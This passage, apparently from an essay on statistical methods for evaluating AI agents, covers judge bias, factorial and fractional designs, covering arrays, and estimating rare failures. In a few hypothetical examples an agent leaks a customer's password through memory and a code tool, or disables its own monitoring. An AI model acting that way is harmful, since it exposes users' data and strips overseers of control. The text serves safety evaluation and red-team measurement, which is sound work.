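In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated how much each source contributes to the uncertainty in an average score. On 141 items from a safety benchmark, differences involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance. In this and a second application, standard errors that ignored choices such as the judge were 53% to 70% too small. Messing also simulated scoring with a single judge and prompt on Chatbot Arena, where people compare pairs of answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the target value only 78%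 of the time, and this share fell as the sample grew.

Judge bias affects an interaction less than it affects an average score. If one judge scores all four cells and is equally lenient in each, the leniency cancels. Bias remains if the judge responds to something that only the combination of capabilities produces. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that judges may prefer longer answers or a certain style. If an agent with both memory and a code tool wrote much longer reports than the other three agents, a judge that prefers long reports would create an interaction in the scores.

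Using several judges makes the estimate of an interaction more precise and shows how much the judges' estimates differ. If those estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points, an evaluation with one judge can't reliably detect an interaction smaller than about 8 points, however many items it has. With three judges, the limit falls to about 5 points. On Messing's safety items, using three judges and three wordings of the judge's prompt instead of one of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much as the original reduced it by only another 5%.

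More judges won't help if they all share the same bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that a judge can agree closely with human raters and still produce false positives. On five-point ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when judge-human agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise to obscure its bias.

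Arawjo recommends having people score a random subset of the items and using their scores to correct the judge's. For an interaction, people would score the answers from all four cells on each selected item. The evaluator calculates the interaction from the judge's scores on all items, then adds the average difference between the human and judge interactions (human minus judge) on the selected items. Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human-scored items. The gain can be modest. If the judge's scores have a squared correlation of 0.4 with human scores, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 1.5 times as many human scores alone.

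The choice of scaffold can matter in the same way. Messing reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals, which reflect only reruns of the same tasks, separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Once Messing allowed for variation between tasks and scaffolds, no pair was clearly separated. Individual models' responses to particular scaffolds had an estimated standard deviation of 3.5 points. A difference of differences between two models and two scaffolds would then have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so an interaction found with one scaffold may not hold with another.

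### Small samples

The 95% intervals used so far rely on a normal approximation, which works best with large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on simulated evaluations. With 100 independent items, 95% intervals for a success rate contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer items. The interval also shrinks to a single point if every result is the same, which is an especially serious problem for rare failures.

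For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard interval that stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption called a prior. For a paired difference between two pass-or-fail scores, Arawjo found that an adjusted interval by Bonett and Price was more reliable in the worst cases than the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues propose. Arawjo also strongly advises against using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, when there are fewer than 100 items. No version of the bootstrap was reliable on paired pass-or-fail data, even with 100 items.

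None of these tests covered an interaction between four cells. With one run per item, an item-level interaction can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so it resembles a five-point rating more than a pass-or-fail score. For paired differences in ratings, Arawjo recommends a simple Bayesian interval. This is a reasonable starting point, but the evaluator should still simulate the planned experiment and check how often the interval contains the true interaction. This check matters most for designs with few items and many runs. The table's figure of 16 items is a theoretical limit, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15.

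### Partial credit

Another way to learn more from each run is to score it in more detail. Wang observes that an agent may do a lot of work and produce only a single pass or fail. A score for partial success could show that the agent completed nine of ten steps.

Partial-credit scores between 0 and 1 usually vary less than pass-or-fail scores with the same average, and never vary more. Miller points out that the formula *p*(1 − *p*) therefore makes the standard error too large for partial-credit scores. Calculating the standard error from the ordinary standard deviation of the scores gives the correct value.

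But partial credit also changes what is measured. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the agent completes each step 80% of the time with neither component, 90% with either one and 100% with both. The proportion of steps completed shows no interaction, but the chance of completing all ten is 11% with neither component, 35% with either one and 100% with both, which is an interaction of 41 percentage points. If only a finished attack causes harm, the partial score would miss this interaction.

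When steps must happen in order, the evaluator can instead record the furthest step reached. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) does this for human participants and analyses the results with a regression for ordered outcomes. That regression uses the log-odds scale, so it has the scale problems described earlier. Full completion should usually remain the main outcome, with partial credit as a secondary outcome that shows where agents get stuck.

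### Shrinking many interactions toward zero

An evaluator who tests many pairs of components can also use the results from all the pairs to improve the estimate for each one. A hierarchical model does this by assuming that the true interactions come from a common distribution and shrinking each estimate toward that distribution's mean, with noisier estimates shrunk more. If the distribution has mean zero and standard deviation *t*, the model multiplies each estimate by *t*² ÷ (*t*² + standard error²).

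Suppose the evaluator tests 20 pairs, each estimate has a standard error of 6 points, and the true interactions have a standard deviation of 3. The multiplier is 9/(9 + 36), or one-fifth, so an estimate of 25 points becomes 5. The typical error falls from 6 points to 2.7. Shrinkage also counteracts the exaggeration that comes from picking the most striking result. Shrinkage might have helped in *More Is Not Always Better*, where adding ten separate interactions made the model's predictions worse.

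The model can badly underestimate the interaction for a pair that is a real exception. If the true interaction is 25 points, the model will estimate about 5, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 10. A model that estimates *t* from the data does better, because the exception raises *t*, but it would still cut the estimate to about 13. This is a serious error in a safety evaluation, because the evaluator is looking for such exceptions.

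A prior that combines two distributions can avoid much of the problem. Suppose it puts 90% of pairs in the narrow distribution and 10% in a much wider one, with a standard deviation of 20 points. An estimate of 25 then shrinks only to about 22, while an estimate of 6 still shrinks to between 1 and 2.

HiBayES, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, makes hierarchical models easier to fit. Luettgau and colleagues argue that these models give more stable estimates when data are scarce, as they often are in expensive agent evaluations. But the choice of prior matters more in those cases. One of their examples uses a prior that scores on related tests differ by only about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. That example has hundreds or thousands of answers per test, enough to outweigh the prior. With less data, a prior that narrow on an interaction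 would hide most of a real effect. In the strong version of the agent example, with 115 unpaired runs per cell, it would shrink a true interaction of 0.87 in log-odds to about 0.03.

Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule is unreliable for ruling out an interaction, because a small test has wide intervals that can easily contain narrower ones. It is safer to check whether the whole interval for the interaction lies below the smallest interaction that matters.

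Assuming a single interaction for every model is a stronger form of pooling. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) estimates how an instruction to reason affects accuracy on one set of questions compared with a control set. Its main analysis gives all seven models the same interaction coefficient, −0.69. In separate analyses, the more capable models produced most of the effect. Among three sizes of the Qwen model, the 14-billion-parameter version showed the largest effect in the raw differences but the smallest in the separate regressions.

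A Bayesian interval can also be misleadingly narrow. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports an interaction whose Bayesian interval is narrower than the interval from a conventional method that adjusts for related items. The paper attributes the difference partly to stronger assumptions and partly to an approximation that understates uncertainty in small samples.

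Hierarchical models can't replace data from missing combinations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, with terms for how well each scaffold suits each AI model. Pooling steadies the estimates for combinations with little data. For an untested combination, though, a hierarchical model of this kind can only use the average behaviour of the AI model and the scaffold, so it predicts no interaction specific to that pair. Evaluators should publish the original estimates and the number of runs for each combination next to the shrunken estimates, so that readers can see which small interactions come from the data and which come from the prior.

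## Testing many factors at once

An agent often has more than two components that a customer can switch on. Ten on/off components make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, and any of the 45 pairs or 120 groups of three components could interact.

A factorial design with many cells can work with few runs in each. If an evaluator runs every cell twice, the main effect of the code tool is estimated by comparing the 1,024 runs that had the tool with the 1,024 that didn't. The same 2,048 runs give the main effects of the other nine components and the interactions of all 45 pairs, each averaged over the settings of the remaining components. The formulas for two factors still apply, with *N* as the total number of runs. Clinical researchers use factorial trials for this reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial that needed 632 patients to test seven components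 of a treatment for depression. Seven separate trials with the same power would each have needed about that many.

Interactions are harder to detect at higher orders, where the order is the number of factors involved. A three-way interaction is the difference between two two-way interactions, each estimated from half the runs. Halving the data doubles the variance of each estimate, and taking the difference doubles it again, so the standard error is twice that of a two-way interaction. The standard error doubles again with each additional factor in the interaction.

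| Effect | Number among ten factors | Standard error | Data needed if it is as large as a main effect | Data needed if each order is half the size of the one before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main effect | 10 | 2*s*/√*N* | 1 | 1 |
| Two-way | 45 | 4*s*/√*N* | 4 | 16 |
| Three-way | 120 | 8*s*/√*N* | 16 | 256 |
| Four-way | 210 | 16*s*/√*N* | 64 | 4,096 |

In the strong version of the agent example, about 200 runs are enough to detect the code tool's main effect of 15 points. Detecting a three-way interaction a quarter as large would take about 52,000 runs.

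Simonsohn's rule on Data Colada, which raised an experiment's sample from 100 participants to 400, leads to a similar conclusion without assuming that effects shrink at each order. Showing that a third condition removes the interaction takes 1,600 participants, because each step doubles both the number of cells and the number of people per cell.

These multiples overstate the data needed when components are useless without each other. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time with all three of its components and 10% of the time otherwise, the three-way interaction is 30 points and each main effect is 7.5 points. The interaction is four times as large as a main effect and has four times the standard error, so it takes no more data to detect.

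### Correcting for 45 tests

An evaluator who tests 45 pairs at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two false positives even if no components interact, and has about a 90% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. An estimate must then be 3.26 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to be significant. Keeping 80% power takes about 2.1 times as many runs. Without the extra runs, power falls from 80% to 32%.

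Dziak, Collins and Wagner (2013), in *FactorialPowerPlan SAS Macro Users' Guide*, advise against the correction for planned tests of main effects and interactions in a factorial experiment. The planners of the depression trial went further and raised the significance threshold to 10%, because they did not want to discard a component that worked. Safety evaluators have a similar reason to be lenient, since missing an interaction is usually a worse mistake for them than a false positive.

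An evaluator who names three of the 45 pairs in advance, and explains the choice, can reasonably test them without correcting for the other 42. An evaluator who looks through all 45 and reports the most striking result should either correct for all 45 tests or repeat the result on new runs. Correction can change conclusions even when there are few tests. In *More Is Not Always Better*, five of six comparisons between agents were significant before a correction for multiple comparisons, and four were significant afterwards.

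The two definitions of an interaction create ambiguity here too. The depression trial was designed to detect main effects and interactions of 0.2 standard deviations. Its 632 patients are enough to detect a main effect of that size, but they are enough for an interaction only if 0.2 means *half* the difference of differences. Dziak and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by requiring users of their software to enter every interaction as a regression coefficient.

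### Running half of the cells

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the cells, chosen so that the most important effects can still be estimated. Suppose the agent has five components: memory, a code tool, planning, web search and sub-agents. A full factorial has 32 cells. A half fraction could use the 16 cells in which an odd number of components is on (five with one component, ten with three, and one with all five). SAS's *The FACTEX Procedure*, the manual for a program that generates such designs, lists the same pattern for five settings of a chemical reactor.

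The pattern is balanced. Each component is on in eight cells and off in eight. Memory and the code tool are both on in four cells and both off in four. Another four cells have memory on and the code tool off, and the last four have the reverse. The evaluator can therefore calculate every main effect and every two-way interaction in the usual way.

However, 16 cell averages allow only 16 separate estimates. The overall average, five main effects and ten two-way interactions use all 16, so the three-way interactions get mixed into the other estimates. The estimated interaction between memory and the code tool also includes half the three-way interaction among planning, search and sub-agents. If that three-way interaction is 20 points, the estimate is 10 points too high, and more runs of the same 16 cells won't correct it. Statisticians call two effects confounded, or aliased, when a design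 can't separate them.

They grade designs by "resolution", written in Roman numerals:

| Resolution | What the design confuses | Cells needed for ten factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| III | Main effects with two-way interactions | 16 |
| IV | Two-way interactions with each other | 32 |
| V | Two-way interactions with three-way interactions | 128 |

SAS recommends a resolution V design if the experimenter can do the number of runs it requires. Otherwise it suggests resolution IV, with follow-up experiments to separate any confounded interactions that are significant.

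Dziak and colleagues point out that a fractional design has the same power as the corresponding full design with the same total number of runs, if the interactions it ignores are negligible. A half fraction therefore halves the number of cells, but the evaluator still needs the same number of runs. Having fewer cells helps a lot if each one requires a separately trained model, or if the evaluator wants to run every item in every cell.

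If software can switch the components on and off, the evaluator may not need a fractional design. They can instead decide each component by a coin toss before every run. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) studies designs like this, where the experimenter sets only the probability of each treatment. With enough runs, the result resembles a full factorial, and no two effects are permanently confounded.

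Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, varied four components of a coding agent that writes input files for a geophysics simulator: a document search, a tool for checking files, a rule that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file, and a memory containing a short cheat sheet. They used a half fraction, running 8 of the 16 possible combinations on 17 tasks, three times each. They chose a factorial design so they wouldn't miss pairs of components that help only when combined.

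The design has resolution IV, so it can reveal an interacting pair of components but can't identify which pair it is. The interaction between the search and the finishing rule is confounded with the interaction between the checking tool and the memory. The sum of the two, calculated from the published cell averages, is about −0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both could be close to zero, or one could be +0.10 and the other −0.12. The estimate is also only about one standard error from zero, and the agent with no added components already scored 0.91, which left little room for improvement.

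Ho and colleagues also ran one combination that the fraction had left out, because their main effects suggested it was promising. It scored 0.911, about the same as the other cells without the document search. An evaluator looking for dangerous combinations can take the same precaution with little extra work by running whichever missing cell the results suggest is the most capable.

### When a pair looks like a single component

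A quarter fraction of the full design for the five-component agent has only eight cells. In the design below, memory, the code tool and planning appear in every combination. Web search is on whenever memory and the code tool are both on or both off, and sub-agents are on whenever an odd number of the first three components is on. The success rates are those of the strong version of the example, and the other three components have no effect.

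| Memory | Code tool | Planning | Web search | Sub-agents | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| off | off | off | on | off | 10% |
| on | off | off | off | on | 15% |
| off | on | off | off | on | 15% |
| on | on | off | on | off | 40% |
| off | off | on | on | on | 10% |
| on | off | on | off | off | 15% |
| off | on | on | off | off | 15% |
| on | on | on | on | on | 40% |

The four cells with web search average 25%, and the four without it average 15%. Web search therefore appears to add 10 points, although it has no effect. Those 10 points are half of the 20-point interaction between memory and the code tool.

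An evaluator who assumed that interactions were negligible would report that all three components are useful and that no pair is dangerous. The developer might then remove web search as a precaution. Adding up the estimated main effects would predict a 30% success rate for an agent with memory and the code tool but no search. The true rate is 40%, but the design never tests that combination. Confounding can also hide an effect. If web search actually lowered success by 10 points, its estimated effect would be zero.

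Rocke (2025), in *Fractional Factorial Designs*, uses the same construction for an experiment on floor wax, and notes that no design with five to seven factors in eight cells can exceed resolution III. His lecture also gives the original data from the SKF bearing experiment, which show how badly such a design could have misled the engineers. Suppose SKF had run only four of its eight cells, using the new cage design when the heat treatment and the fit were both new or both old, and the old cage otherwise. The two bearings with the new cage lasted 19 and 128 hours, and the two with the old cage lasted 26 and 25. The engineers would have credited the new cage with 48 extra hours on average, when in the full experiment it added about 8.

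Resolution III designs are still useful when there is good reason to think that interactions are small. A search for dangerous combinations is meant to find out whether interactions are small, so it should use a resolution V or full factorial design where possible.

### Covering arrays

Software testers also have too many combinations to test, but they usually only need to know whether some combination of settings makes a program fail, not how much each setting contributes. For this they use covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every combination of settings of any two factors, or any three, at least once.

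Covering arrays can be very small. For five on/off factors, Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* gives one array that covers every pair in 6 tests and another that covers every triple in 11. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* covers every triple of ten on/off factors in 13 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. This is possible because each test includes 120 of the 960 possible three-way settings. The number of tests grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of factors, and NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors.

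Whether testing all triples is enough depends on how many factors it takes to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system. A single factor triggered 67% of the failures, two or fewer triggered 93%, and three or fewer triggered 98%. The paper also discusses earlier research on recalled medical devices, in which testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the faults and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six conditions.

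Testing only pairs is less reliable than the first two of these results suggest. When all pairs were tested in a NASA spacecraft's planning software, the tests found over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of others. NIST warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when the stakes are high.

This evidence comes from failures that someone noticed and explained. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls had enough information to count the conditions involved. Failures that need many conditions are probably harder to diagnose, so they may be more common than the records suggest. Kuhn and colleagues also limit their conclusion to software that has a small number of discrete settings and doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. An agent that takes 80 actions to complete a task doesn't fit that description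 well.

Randomness also increases the number of runs needed. A covering array guarantees that each combination occurs in at least one test, which is enough for ordinary software because the same input gives the same result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent's answers and tool calls can change when a tester repeats the same test. If memory and the code tool together let an agent complete a dangerous task 40% of the time, a single run of that combination misses the danger 60% of the time, while six runs give a 95% chance of at least one success. If the success rate is 5%, the same chance requires 59 runs of each test, so the array of 13 tests requires 767 runs.

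The evaluator also can't tell what caused a single success in one of those runs, because the agent with neither component succeeds 10% of the time. Finding the cause would require comparing success rates, and a covering array is too small and too unbalanced to do that well. It is better suited to detecting behaviour that should never occur, such as an agent disabling its own monitoring, because one occurrence is enough to justify an investigation.

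Arif and Hartung (2026) try to avoid testing larger combinations of factors. Their tool, TestifAI, tests image and language classifiers on inputs altered in one or two ways and predicts the results for three or four alterations at once. Its overall error was below 7%, and it used 60% to 80% fewer model runs. This makes it useful for estimating average robustness but much less useful for ruling out danger, because tests of one or two components cannot detect a capability that appears only when three are present.

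### Screening in stages

Another way to save effort is to run a small experiment on all the factors and then study the ones that seem to matter. This is a standard use of fractional designs, and *Selected illustrations of fractional factorial screening experiments*, from the British standards body BSI, collects six examples.

For agents, screening saves relatively few runs. Suppose that two of ten components interact by 10 points, that each of the two has a main effect of 10 points, and that results have the maximum possible variance. With about 1,080 runs and a lenient 10% significance threshold, each of these two components has a 95% chance of passing the first stage. Roughly one of the other eight will pass by luck. Testing the three resulting pairs with 80% power, after correcting for three tests, takes another 4,200 runs. The whole procedure uses about 5,300 runs and has a 72% chance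 of finding the interaction. A single experiment that tests all 45 pairs needs about 5,900 runs for the same chance.

Dropping a factor saves very little data because all 45 pairs share the same runs. Screening reduces the number of cells far more, since three surviving components need only eight. Screening is therefore most useful when each cell takes a lot of work to build.

The first stage should be a factorial experiment, because an evaluator who adds one component at a time to the basic agent will discard two components that don't help alone, even if they help a lot together. A factorial screen can still miss a component whose effects cancel out on average, as map-reduce's nearly did on the sycophancy questions.

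An evaluator who tests the fully equipped agent first and finds it harmless can safely stop only if components never interfere with each other. With the small Llama model in *More Is Not Always Better*, the agent with all five components scored 0.177 over ten repetitions, compared with 0.233 for the agent with tools alone.

### Choosing combinations from threat models

None of these designs uses knowledge of what the components do. Evaluators can use a threat model, a description of how someone or something could cause a particular harm, to decide which combinations should get the most runs.

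*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a framework based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. The framework divides an AI system and its surroundings into "aspects": the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its access to tools and other resources, and the parts of society it could affect. In the aspect interaction analysis step, assessors ask whether pairs of aspects together would open a new route to harm, make an existing risk worse or change its nature.

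For three or more aspects, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from a catalogue of known and imagined threats instead of examining every combination. Their example is a system with advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer network. Together these could allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would make possible.

This analysis produces judgements that place likelihood and severity in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide. But it can greatly reduce the number of runs needed for the measurements that follow. An evaluator who tests five named pairs instead of all 45 needs about 1.5 times as many runs as a single test would, rather than 2.1 times. If the threat model also predicts that the components will reinforce each other, a one-sided test lowers this to 1.3 times. A threat model often specifies the whole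 configuration, so the evaluator may be able to skip the interaction and test that configuration against a danger threshold, which took about 600 runs in the mild version of the example.

Threat models include only combinations that people have thought of, and experts can overlook an important one for decades, as the bearing manufacturers did. It seems sensible to spend most of the budget on combinations from threat models and keep some for randomly chosen configurations, which might reveal something nobody expected.

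### The price of one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator wants 80% power, after a Bonferroni correction, to detect a 10-point interaction in any of the 45 pairs of ten agent components. The evaluator uses a resolution V design with 128 cells and runs each cell once on every task in a shared set. With the variances used earlier for paired designs (0.02 between items and 0.12 between runs), this takes about 60 tasks, or 7,680 runs.

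Running agents in parallel can keep the experiment short. The basic agent that Ho and colleagues tested took about seven minutes on one representative task. At that speed, 7,680 runs would take about 900 hours of agent time, or about nine hours with 100 agents running at once.

Grading with a language model is cheap. Ho and colleagues paid $5 to $7 for about 650 calls to a small model that classified the agent's errors, plus four calls to a larger one. At about a cent per call, grading every run once would cost roughly $60 to $80, or $180 to $250 with three judges.

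Most of the cost comes from running the agent, and it depends on the model and the length of the task. The evaluation would cost about $7,700 at an assumed $1 per run, or about $77,000 at $10 per run, which is more realistic for long tasks with an expensive model. Testing a single pair named in advance, with the same variances and 10-point target, takes 1,568 runs, which would cost about $16,000 at $10 per run.

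Testing three-way interactions costs even more. A design that separates all 120 of them from one another needs 512 of the 1,024 cells. With the same 60 tasks, that is 30,720 runs, or about $307,000 at $10 per run. This design would detect three-way interactions of roughly 11 points after correction, if they vary between tasks no more than the two-way interactions do.

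## Rare failures that need several conditions together

A conjunctive failure happens only when several conditions are present together. For example, an agent might save a customer's password in its long-term memory and publish it with its code tool in a later session. The agent needs memory to retain the password between sessions and the code tool to publish it. Suppose this happens in 2% of runs when the agent has both components and never otherwise.

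The interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 percentage points. The code tool adds nothing without memory and 2 points with it, so its main effect is 1 point, half the interaction. Detecting the interaction therefore takes no more runs than detecting the main effect, as in the earlier examples of components that are useless alone.

These failures are hard to find because they are rare and can occur only in the cell where all the conditions are present. An evaluator has to run that cell enough times to have a good chance of seeing one.

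### How many runs it takes to see one failure

If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*), which is roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

| Failure rate in the fourth cell | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Average number of runs until the first failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
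| 10% | 29 | 10 |
| 2% | 149 | 50 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10,000 |

At $10 per run, looking in a single cell for a failure that occurs in 0.01% of runs would cost about $300,000, nearly as much as the previous section's experiment on all 120 three-way interactions.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared these requirements with the sizes of eight public test suites. Seven of the suites have at least the 299 items needed for a failure rate of 1%. The largest has 2,100 items, which is too few for a rate of 0.1%. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used suite.

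The run counts in the table include only runs in the cell where the failure can happen. In a balanced experiment, only a quarter of the runs have two given components switched on, and an eighth have three. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of the runs in its cell, an evaluator therefore needs about 1,200 runs in total if the failure requires two components, and about 2,400 if it requires three. An evaluator who already suspects a particular combination can avoid most of those runs by testing only that cell.

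The runs should also cover many different items. Suppose the 2% average comes from a tenth of the items, on which the agent fails 20% of the time. Running 100 items once each gives an 87% chance of seeing a failure, while running five items 20 times each gives only a 41% chance, because there is a 59% chance that none of the five is vulnerable.

### What zero failures can rule out

The same equation gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate when *n* runs produce no failures. The limit is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. The upper limit is about 3% after 100 runs without a failure and about 1% after 300.

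Drug regulators require this rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. In an agent evaluation, the subgroups are the cells. An evaluator who sees no failures in 400 runs, 100 in each of four cells, can report an upper limit of 0.75% for the average across the cells, but the limit for the agent with both components is still 3%.

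The upper limit can be far above the true failure rate, so it should not be read as an estimate. Zero failures in 30 runs give a limit of about 10%, even if the true rate is one in a million. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three, which gives this limit, can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. But the limit does show how much harm the test hasn't ruled out. After 299 clean runs, 10,000 uses of the same configuration could still produce about 100 failures.

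### Searching for a failure and testing for an interaction

Suppose an evaluator runs each of the four cells 100 times, and the true failure rate is 2% in the fourth cell and 0% in the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%.

Showing that failures are more common in that cell is much harder. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, calculates how often the failures would be split at least this unevenly if the cells had the same failure rate. If the evaluator compares the fourth cell with one other cell, five failures against none is not quite significant at the 5% level, because five coin tosses all land on the same side about 6% of the time. The fourth cell therefore needs at least six failures, but the expected number is two, so the test has only about 2% power.

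Comparing the fourth cell with the other three combined raises the power to about 32%. Chance would put all the failures in the fourth cell much less often under this comparison, so three failures are enough for a significant result. Reaching 80% power takes about 213 runs per cell, while the first comparison needs nearly 400 in each of its two cells. As with the planned contrasts described earlier, additive effects can look like an interaction in this test if either component causes failures by itself.

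The same 400 runs therefore work fairly well as a search but poorly as a test. The two tasks also need different stopping rules. In a search, the evaluator can stop at the first confirmed failure, which proves that the failure is possible, or after the number of runs in the table above. A test needs a fixed number of runs, or a rule for early stopping that accounts for repeated looks at the data. Otherwise the evaluator could keep adding runs until chance produced a significant result.

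If an evaluator stops at the first failure, dividing one by the number of runs overestimates the failure rate on average. When the true rate is 2%, the estimate averages 8%, because the first failure sometimes comes very early.

Finding a failure in a search can greatly reduce the number of runs the later test needs. If the agent fails 20% of the time on the item where the evaluator saw the failure, 21 new runs of that item in each cell give about 80% power in the comparison with the other three cells combined, for a total of 84 runs instead of about 850. The result applies only to that item, but it can show whether removing either component prevents the failure.

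### Why logistic regression breaks down

Many analysts would fit a logistic regression to the four cells, but if a cell has no failures, its log-odds are minus infinity. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, then has no finite estimate for at least one coefficient. Statisticians call this separation, and *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?* gives a two-by-two table with one zero as its simplest case.

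Software may not make separation obvious. *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization* explains that a program may still print finite coefficients, but their values depend on when it stopped calculating, and the standard errors grow towards infinity. More runs often fix separation when cells are empty by chance, but not when the failure truly requires both conditions, because the other three cells then stay empty however many runs the evaluator adds.

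A common remedy is Firth's method, which adds a penalty that always keeps the coefficients finite. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* describes it as a reliable alternative to maximum likelihood for this reason. For a two-by-two experiment with an interaction term, the method is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a success to each cell.

If the evaluator saw two failures in the fourth cell and none elsewhere, with 100 runs per cell, Firth's method would estimate that the interaction multiplies the odds of failure by about 5. This estimate is finite but nearly useless, because its approximate 95% interval runs from 0.04 to more than 700. The method also gives each cell without failures an estimated failure rate of about 0.5%, which comes entirely from the added half-failure. If the true rate is zero, this would be a serious overestimate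 for a system with millions of users.

Ratios of failure rates have a similar problem, because the ratio is infinite when the cell in the denominator has no failures. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* says that researchers often take this to mean their sample was too small, and argues that this is unreasonable. For example, twenty failures in one cell and none in another are strong evidence of a difference even though the ratio is infinite. *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios* lists the usual alternatives, including absolute differences, small corrections to the counts and Bayesian methods.

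Percentage points are the simplest choice here. The estimated interaction is 2 points, but the usual standard error formula treats the failure rates in the three cells with no failures as known to be zero. A Bayesian analysis that adds half a failure and half a success to each cell allows for uncertainty in those rates, and gives an interaction of about 2 points with a standard deviation of about 2 points. The evaluator should also report the raw counts, since "2, 0, 0 and 0 failures in 100 runs each" is easier to interpret than any of these estimates.

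### Estimating rare failures from small tests

Several recent methods estimate failure rates that would take too many ordinary runs to measure. A model that refuses a harmful request may still have a small probability of answering it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for 100 to 1,000 requests and use the highest values to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

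Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 gets a harmful answer about once in 9 million attempts, and the most dangerous in 1,000 gets one about once in 3,000 attempts. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 16 and 8. If this value keeps halving with each tenfold increase in requests, it will be 4 for the worst request in 10,000 and 2 for the worst in 100,000, or probabilities of about 2% and 14%. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of curve to the ten highest values in the test set.

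They tested the method on Claude models from 2024, predicting the worst request among up to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings for one set of misuse tests, 72% were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The average error in those tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

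Other methods make failures more common and then correct the estimate to account for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe and sample answers from the altered version. If that version is 100 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, the answer counts as one-hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

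Angell and colleagues also show how much ordinary testing misses. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. After 10,000 random attempts at each request, 74% had received at least one harmful answer. But their method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on single answers rather than agents.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead uses a method that gradually identifies the inputs most likely to cause errors. For error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million runs to match this precision at an error rate of 0.01%. The method works because errors cluster in certain kinds of input.

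In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages. They keep the prompts that produced the most severe behaviour, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, three stages reach behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. They warn against reading these estimates as rates in real use, because the prompts were artificial and built from another model's vocabulary.

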